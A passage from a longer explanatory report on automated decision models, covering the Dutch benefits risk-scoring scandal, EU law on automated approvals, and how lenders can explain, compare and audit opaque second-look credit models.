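From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk model to choose which childcare and housing benefit claims its staff should check before it paid them. In 2020 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described how this worked for childcare claims. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, to give each claim a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores, in principle including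 all those above 0.8. The office automatically awarded the benefit to families whose claims it had not selected for a check.

Staff could not see which indicators had raised a claim's score, and the office confirmed that they did not know why the system had selected a case. They could withhold payment and ask the family for documents. The office said it wanted to correct errors early to spare families large repayments later. That aim was reasonable, but staff who did not know which detail looked suspicious could not resolve a case by checking only that detail.

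One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. People without it received higher risk scores, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not mean it had used nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this, since the indicator separated Dutch nationals from everyone else. The cabinet did acknowledge that parents with foreign or dual nationality were more likely to face investigation. The indicator also made it easier for citizens to be approved for their benefit without a check.

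The model was part of a larger scandal in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some had to repay large sums after minor mistakes, such as a missing signature. Amnesty reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which rewarded it for taking money back even when an accusation was wrong. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

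The benefits office later studied the nearly 93,000 claims the model had selected, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), and found that staff had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. In a sample of 100 childcare claims that staff had stopped, they had asked for information in 92 cases, received no complete reply in 88 of those, and sent a reminder in only six of the 88. Some of these families may have been entitled to the benefit but failed to answer a letter, so the high rate may not mean that the model was good at finding incorrect claims. If the office then used these families' claims as examples of incorrect ones, the model would have learned to select people who were unlikely to reply.

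The office also compared the model's selections with claims that other checks had selected. These are the results for childcare benefit.

| | Selected by the model | Selected by another check |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Staff requested information | 448 | 499 |
| No complete reply | 221 | 197 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Staff marked the person for future manual checks | 233 | 186 |

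The office found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly overall. Staff sent these people reminders more often, although they also marked more of them for future checks. But the office had also labelled the comparison claims high-risk, because they involved large amounts of money, so the study can't show whether the label itself made staff stricter. It also did not assess whether the model had selected the right people.

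### How European law treats favourable decisions

European law has treated automated approvals and refusals differently since at least 1995. The Data Protection Directive of that year gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated assessments of them. Article 15 made an exception for contracts if the decision granted the person's request or the company had safeguards, such as letting the person give their point of view. A lender needed those safeguards to refuse a loan automatically, but not to approve one.

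The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, has no such general exception. Article 22 permits fully automated significant decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Germany kept the older distinction for insurance in Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which allows insurers to automate decisions about services under an insurance contract if they grant the request.

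The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, doubts that favourable decisions escape Article 22. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) points out that a system that labels 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%, by labelling them low-risk. In the authority's view, the test is whether that type of decision could significantly affect people, even if a particular result is positive. It accepts automatic tax assessments that follow the taxpayer's own return, because the risk profile doesn't change the amount of tax.

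For flagged cases, the authority considers human review meaningful only if the official understands how the selection works and how it influences the decision. The staff who checked Dutch benefit claims would probably not have met this standard. The authority also advises public bodies not to use selection rules whose criteria can't be properly tested, such as the weights in a neural network, because people might be unable to challenge such rules in court. This is a regulator's advice, not a court ruling, but it has had some effect. In August 2025 the regulator asked the Dutch tax authority to plan a test of its selection tools against several of these conditions (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

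The EU's highest court ruled on credit scoring in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to the Dutch advice, the ruling means that a credit score has a significant effect under Article 22 if the bank almost always follows it. When a model gives refused applicants a second look, a low score always leaves the refusal in place, so the same reasoning could apply even though the lender calls the model an approval tool.

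Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so someone who got the loan they wanted would rarely qualify. An applicant declined by both models might qualify, and the lender would then have to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Reasons from the primary model alone would probably not be enough.

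The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change Article 86's start date, but the article depends on those rules to define a high-risk system, so postponing them could delay it in practice.

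### How lending differs

In a typical automated second look, no person reviews an applicant whom the second model rejects. The score therefore can't bias a reviewer, but nobody can catch something that both models missed. If a lender sent borderline cases to loan officers, it would have to decide whether to show the officers the second model's score. A score without reasons might make them suspicious but give them nothing specific to check, as in the Dutch benefits office.

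Lenders also have better evidence about their approvals. EviCore's score and Canada's visa rules predict what a reviewer would decide, so either can appear accurate by repeating reviewers' mistakes. A credit model predicts repayment, which the lender can eventually check for the people it approved.

The financial incentives usually differ too. EviCore could make money by reducing spending on care, while a lender earns nothing from someone it refuses. A second-look lender therefore seems more likely to approve too many people than too few. But this can change quickly if the investors who fund its loans withdraw, and the lender could then raise the second cut-off.

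Suppose the lender does so in the earlier example and cuts second-look approvals from 100 to 60. It now refuses 40 people it would have approved a month before. If its notices give only the primary model's reasons, these people might read that their credit history was too short, even though that would not have stopped them getting a loan the previous month. This follows from the two-model rule, regardless of what EviCore did, but the former employees' accounts make it more plausible that a company would use an approval threshold to control refusals.

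None of the three cases gives a rate of wrongful refusals that could be applied to lending. The Dutch figure of 60% to 70% partly reflects strict benefit rules and unanswered letters, and EviCore's refusal rates depend on which treatments it reviews. To measure the effect in its own program, a lender would need to record every change to the second cut-off and count the applicants who would have had a different result under the old one.

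## Can the second model be explained, or checked in other ways?

An opaque second model is hard to justify if an explainable one would approve nearly the same people. If the opaque model is clearly better, the lender can still estimate its reasons with post hoc tools, some of which have done well in tests. The lender can also check the program in several ways that don't require explaining the model, such as making small loans to a random sample of applicants whom both models declined.

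### Whether the opacity is necessary

A second look can find good borrowers through new data without a complex model, as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs did with rent and bank records. A lender could put the same records into a machine-learning model with a restricted structure. One common restriction, a monotonic constraint, fixes the direction of an input's effect, so that an extra overdraft can never raise an applicant's score. FinRegLab notes that some machine-learning models may be not much harder to understand than conventional ones, depending on their developers' choices.

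The loss of accuracy is uncertain. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues from FinRegLab and Stanford built four models from the credit bureau records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

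| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Complex neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees added together) | 652 | 0.871 |

The complex models did better, but they also had many more inputs, so complexity may not explain the whole gap. Companies in the study built six more models from the same data. One had only 20 inputs and a design meant to make it more transparent, and another had monotonic constraints. The published table doesn't show which model got which score, but the lowest of the six was 0.844, so neither restricted model scored more than 0.027 below the best one.

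*Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), by Zest AI, is much less favourable to restricted models. It claims that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". Zest AI sells machine-learning credit models, so it has an obvious interest in this claim, and the scores above only partly support it. Zest AI's stronger objection is that even a simple credit model may have a few dozen inputs, so nobody can work out the reasons for a refusal just by looking at the equation, and lenders already use computers to do it.

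A lender can measure the cost for its own program by training an explainable second-look model on the same data as the opaque one. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the better second-look model approved 900 good payers and 50 defaulters, for a profit of $120,000. Suppose an explainable model would approve 860 good payers and 52 defaulters, for a profit of $102,000. The opaque model would then earn the lender $18,000 more and approve 40 more people who would repay. That gain may justify using it, but the lender should first subtract whatever it spends on the extra checks an opaque model needs.

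FinRegLab reports that some banks already build a more traditional model as a benchmark and generally propose a complex model only if it predicts better. Banks differ on how much better it has to be.

### How Shapley values assign reasons

The most widely used post hoc methods rely on Shapley values, which began in game theory as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In lending, the players are the model's inputs, and the method divides among them the gap between an applicant's score and that of a reference group, often approved borrowers.

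Take the applicant from the earlier example who scored 44 on a cash-flow model with a cut-off of 50. Suppose a typical approved borrower has no overdrafts and regular deposits, and scores 60. The applicant has four overdrafts and irregular deposits. The model gives these scores (all invented):

| | Regular deposits | Irregular deposits |
|---|---|---|
| **No overdrafts** | 60 | 56 |
| **Four overdrafts** | 54 | 44 |

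To get from 60 to 44, the method changes one input at a time. If it adds the overdrafts first, they cost 6 points and the irregular deposits then cost 10. If it starts with the deposits, they cost 4 points and the overdrafts then cost 12. The Shapley value of each input is its average cost over both orders:

overdrafts = (6 + 12) / 2 = 9

irregular deposits = (10 + 4) / 2 = 7

The two values add up to 16, the full gap. On its own, one problem would have taken off 6 points and the other 4. The remaining 6 points come from the combination of the two problems, and the method splits them equally between them.

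With three inputs there are six possible orders, and with ten there are more than three million. Software therefore uses shortcuts, and the best-known package for this is SHAP. Zest AI says that Shapley values can be calculated exactly for models made of decision trees, and argues that they are the "only defensible way" to explain a machine-learning model. But even exact values depend on which borrowers the applicant is compared with, and the calculation can't show which comparison is right. If the lender compares her with borrowers who also have irregular deposits but no overdrafts, the gap is 12 points and the overdrafts account for all of it. Her irregular deposits are then no longer listed as a reason, although neither she nor the model has changed.

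Other methods can give different answers. One simple method corrects each of the applicant's problems separately and records how much her score improves. This gives 12 points for the overdrafts and 10 for the deposits. The total is 22, although the gap is only 16, because the method counts twice the extra points she loses for having both problems. Another method, called LIME, fits a simple straight-line model to the scores of imaginary applicants who resemble the real one, and uses that model to identify the reasons. It works badly if scores change abruptly among similar applicants.

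### Tests of the explanation tools

Blattner, Stark and colleagues also tested explanation tools. They took 3,000 applicants whom a lender would have refused because the XGBoost model put their risk of default above 10%. They used each of nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

In one test, the researchers looked for applicants who closely matched the refused person on those four inputs. If the inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the matching applicants too. In the other test, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the model would then approve the applicant. These are the average results for the two complex models.

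| How the four inputs were chosen | Matching applicants the model would approve (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much each input raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The four SHAP tools in the table did well, while LIME was hardly better than chance. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, presumably because a straight line describes that model well. The setup also mattered. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list an input that had helped the applicant. With one of these tools, the model would have approved 24% of the matching applicants.

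Even with the best tool, changing four inputs got only 15% of refused applicants approved. Some refused applicants were far above the risk limit, and a model with hundreds of inputs gives little weight to each. So a notice with four accurate reasons may leave out most of what the applicant would have to change.

The good tools also gave different results. For the complex models, pairs of the four best SHAP tools had an average of only 1.8 of their four listed inputs in common, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Some of these differences are harmless, since one tool may list late payments in the past 30 days and another late payments in the past 90. But sorting the inputs into 56 broader categories raised the average for the complex models only to 2.1.

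Lenders have since developed ways to deal with some of these problems. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose four largest Shapley values all concern late card payments. If the lender sends these as four separate reasons, the applicant never learns about her high credit use or her bankruptcy. Adding the four values together as one reason leaves room for the others. The lender can then test each reason by replacing all the inputs behind it with those of a real, low-risk applicant. The score should improve, and the reason should fall down the list.

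This evidence weakens the argument that lenders have to leave the second-look model out of their notices because they can't explain it. A lender that uses a well-tested SHAP tool could probably name the main factors behind many second refusals, and its tests would supply the sort of validation that the CFPB's withdrawn circular called for. Naming those factors would be harder if a vendor kept the model secret. However, the 2023 study used simplified versions of lenders' models and did not turn the inputs into the wording that applicants see. It also looked only at refusals, so it did not test whether the tools can explain approvals. A lender could test this by replacing the inputs that supposedly justified an approval with those of a twice-declined applicant and checking whether the score falls.

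### Simple models or targeted audits

Regulators face a similar choice between banning complex models and allowing them with some form of audit. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses this choice mathematically. It assumes that the regulator and the lender want somewhat different things, and that the regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, only a short summary such as the weights of five inputs in a linear approximation.

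The regulator can require a model so simple that the summary describes it completely. The lender then can't hide anything, but the model's predictions get worse. Or the regulator can allow any model whose summary matches the values the regulator has set. Predictions stay more accurate, but the lender can still design the parts the summary leaves out however it likes.

Let *L* be the score the lender would most like to give an applicant and *R* the score the regulator would prefer. If the two sides disagree about the right scores, allowing a complex model with an audit is better for the regulator when:

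(average squared error in summarising *L* − *R*) < (average squared error in summarising *R*)

So for an audit to be better than a simple model, the disagreement has to be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. Suppose a simple model would typically miss the ideal score by 4 points, while the audit would miss the disagreement by 1 point. The audit is better, because 1² is less than 4². A disagreement can be easy to summarise if it is about a single input. For example, a credit line secured on a home might be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. If the regulator cares more about recessions, an audit of that input could resolve the disagreement even if the rest of the model is very complicated. If the disagreement is spread over hundreds of interactions, no short summary will capture it, and a simple model may be better.

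The regulator should therefore ask about the inputs most closely connected with the disagreement, rather than for the summary that best describes the model overall. If it is worried about a racial gap in approvals, these are the inputs that best predict an applicant's race, even if they are only weakly related to default.

The authors tried this on credit bureau files from about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They assumed that the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying, and that the regulator wanted a smaller gap between minority applicants and others.

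| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five inputs | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | About 0 | 0.1031 |

Both audited models had a smaller gap and a lower error than the simple one. In a second exercise, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The audited models again did better than the simple one, but the targeted audit was barely better than the general one. That exercise included 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed. These people resemble second-look applicants, but the authors had no repayment records for them and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad ones.

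These results favour complex models that someone audits, which is different from an opaque second look that nobody examines. The regulator also needs to know what to look for. Since the CFPB's 2026 rule, federal regulators applying ECOA have had little reason to set a target for unequal approvals, although a state might.

Another result in the paper probably doesn't help second-look lenders. If the regulator and the lender agree on how likely each kind of applicant is to repay, and differ only in which applicants they care about most, a flexible model needs no audit because it can be accurate for everyone. But this assumes that the lender has plenty of data, covering every kind of applicant. Because of selective labels, lenders have very little repayment data on the applicants a second look is for.

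### Six checks and what they catch

A lender can combine the following checks. Only one of them depends on an explanation of individual results.

| Check | Failure it can catch | Needs an explanation? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store reasons for approvals | Approvals based on bad data or a suspect input | Yes | Testing the explanation tool |
| Compare with an explainable model | Needless opacity, or unequal approvals | No | Maintaining another model |
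| Approve a random few below the cut-off | False denials | No | Defaults |
| Review a sample of approvals | Wrong data, unaffordable loans | No, but it helps | Staff time and some delay |
| Halt the program at a default limit | Too many false approvals | No | Good applicants refused after a false alarm |
| Set an end date | A trial that becomes permanent by neglect | No | Staff time, and lost approvals if the program lapses |

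**Reasons for approvals.** The lender can run its explanation tool on every second-look approval and keep the results. If regular deposits are the main reason for 40% of approvals one month and 70% the next, the applicants may have changed, or a data supplier may have started counting deposits twice, an error that borrowers are unlikely to report. FinRegLab adds that banks that monitor hundreds of inputs separately can waste time on shifts that barely affect the results, and that some now give more weight to the inputs that matter most.

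The lender should also store the inputs and the model version. It could then work out the reasons again if a better tool became available or a regulator wanted a different comparison group. Storing this data is cheap, and useful even if the lender doesn't trust any current tool.

A second-look lender could use a swapset analysis to compare its opaque model with an explainable one on the same declined applicants. Suppose the opaque model approves 100 people and the explainable model would approve 80 of them. The lender could approve those 80 without the opaque model, so it can concentrate its other checks on the remaining 20. If those 20 mostly come from one region or age group, or default much more often than the 80, the opaque model adds less than its approval count suggests. The comparison shows which applicants only the opaque model approves, but not why it approves them or whether the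 people both models refuse would have repaid.

**Random approvals.** To find out whether rejected applicants would repay, the lender has to lend to some of them. In the example of 10,000 applicants, the better second-look model leaves 2,100 good payers and 950 defaulters without a loan. If the lender picked 100 of these 3,050 applicants at random and gave them ordinary loans, about 31 would default. At a profit of $300 on each good loan and a loss of $3,000 on each default, the experiment would cost about $72,000, more than half the program's profit. With loans a tenth of the size, it might cost about $7,000.

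A sample of 100 would usually estimate the default rate to within about nine percentage points. The lender would learn that it was refusing between 1,800 and 2,400 people who would repay. This is a rough estimate, but the lender's ordinary records can't provide one at all. If the lender mainly wants to know whether its cut-off is too strict, it could sample more people from just below the cut-off, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and adjusts its estimates for this.

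The lender can cap its losses by fixing the number and size of the loans in advance. A hundred loans of $500 can't lose more than $50,000 of principal. Stopping once losses reached a set amount would protect the lender less, because it would probably have made all the loans before the first defaults appeared. The drawback of small loans is that someone who can repay $500 may not be able to repay $5,000.

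Defaulting also harms borrowers, so the lender should exclude anyone who clearly can't afford the payments and be lenient with those who fall behind. For most mortgages, the lender would have to establish each borrower's ability to repay anyway, so the method is better suited to small personal loans and credit cards.

**Review of approvals.** US disability benefits offer a precedent for checking favourable decisions. State agencies make the initial decisions for the Social Security Administration, and the Social Security Act requires the administration to review at least half of the agencies' disability insurance awards before acting on them. As far as feasible, it must choose the awards most likely to be wrong.

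A lender could likewise check the data behind some second-look approvals before it pays out. Checking the most doubtful cases would find more errors for the same effort, but the lender should also check some at random to learn how common errors are overall. If it found no errors in 100 random cases, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 3%. Reviewing half of all approvals, as the Social Security Act requires, would probably cost too much for small loans normally approved in seconds.

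The comparison with disability benefits is limited because a Social Security reviewer can decide whether the medical evidence meets the legal definition of disability, while a loan reviewer can't tell from the file whether someone will repay. An explanation would at least show the loan reviewer which inputs to check first.

**Default limits.** The lender can decide before launch to stop making second-look approvals if too many borrowers default. In the earlier example, 5.3% of the borrowers approved by the better model would default, compared with 14.3% for the weaker model, and the lender breaks even at 9.1%. Suppose it halts the program if 19 or more of the first 200 borrowers default. It would have about a 1% chance of halting the better model by mistake, and about a 2% chance of letting the weaker one continue. If the limit were based on only the first 20 borrowers, the result would depend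 much more on chance.

The result comes late, and the lender keeps approving people in the meantime. It could limit the number of approvals until the first 200 loans have had time to go bad. Another weakness of judging a model by its outcomes, as Blattner, Nelson and Spiess point out, is that bad luck can look like a bad choice. If defaults rise in a recession, the lender can compare second-look borrowers with people who only just passed the primary model. A rise in both groups suggests that the economy caused it, although the lender may still have to stop second-look approvals if it is losing money. A default limit also gives staff a reason to be too cautious, since it penalises false approvals but not false denials.

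FinRegLab advises lenders to plan when they will reassess a second-look model. This advice would be more effective with a fixed date, such as two years after launch, on which the program ends unless a named person extends it. The lender should write down in advance what results would justify each option. If the explainable model does almost as well on declined applicants, it should replace the opaque one. If silent scoring shows that the opaque model is also better at spotting defaulters among people who pass the primary model, the lender may want to use it for everyone. The lender would then have to explain every refusal made with the opaque model, so it should have tested its explanation tool by the end date. Letting the program lapse also has a downside, because in the example 900 people who would repay would again be refused.
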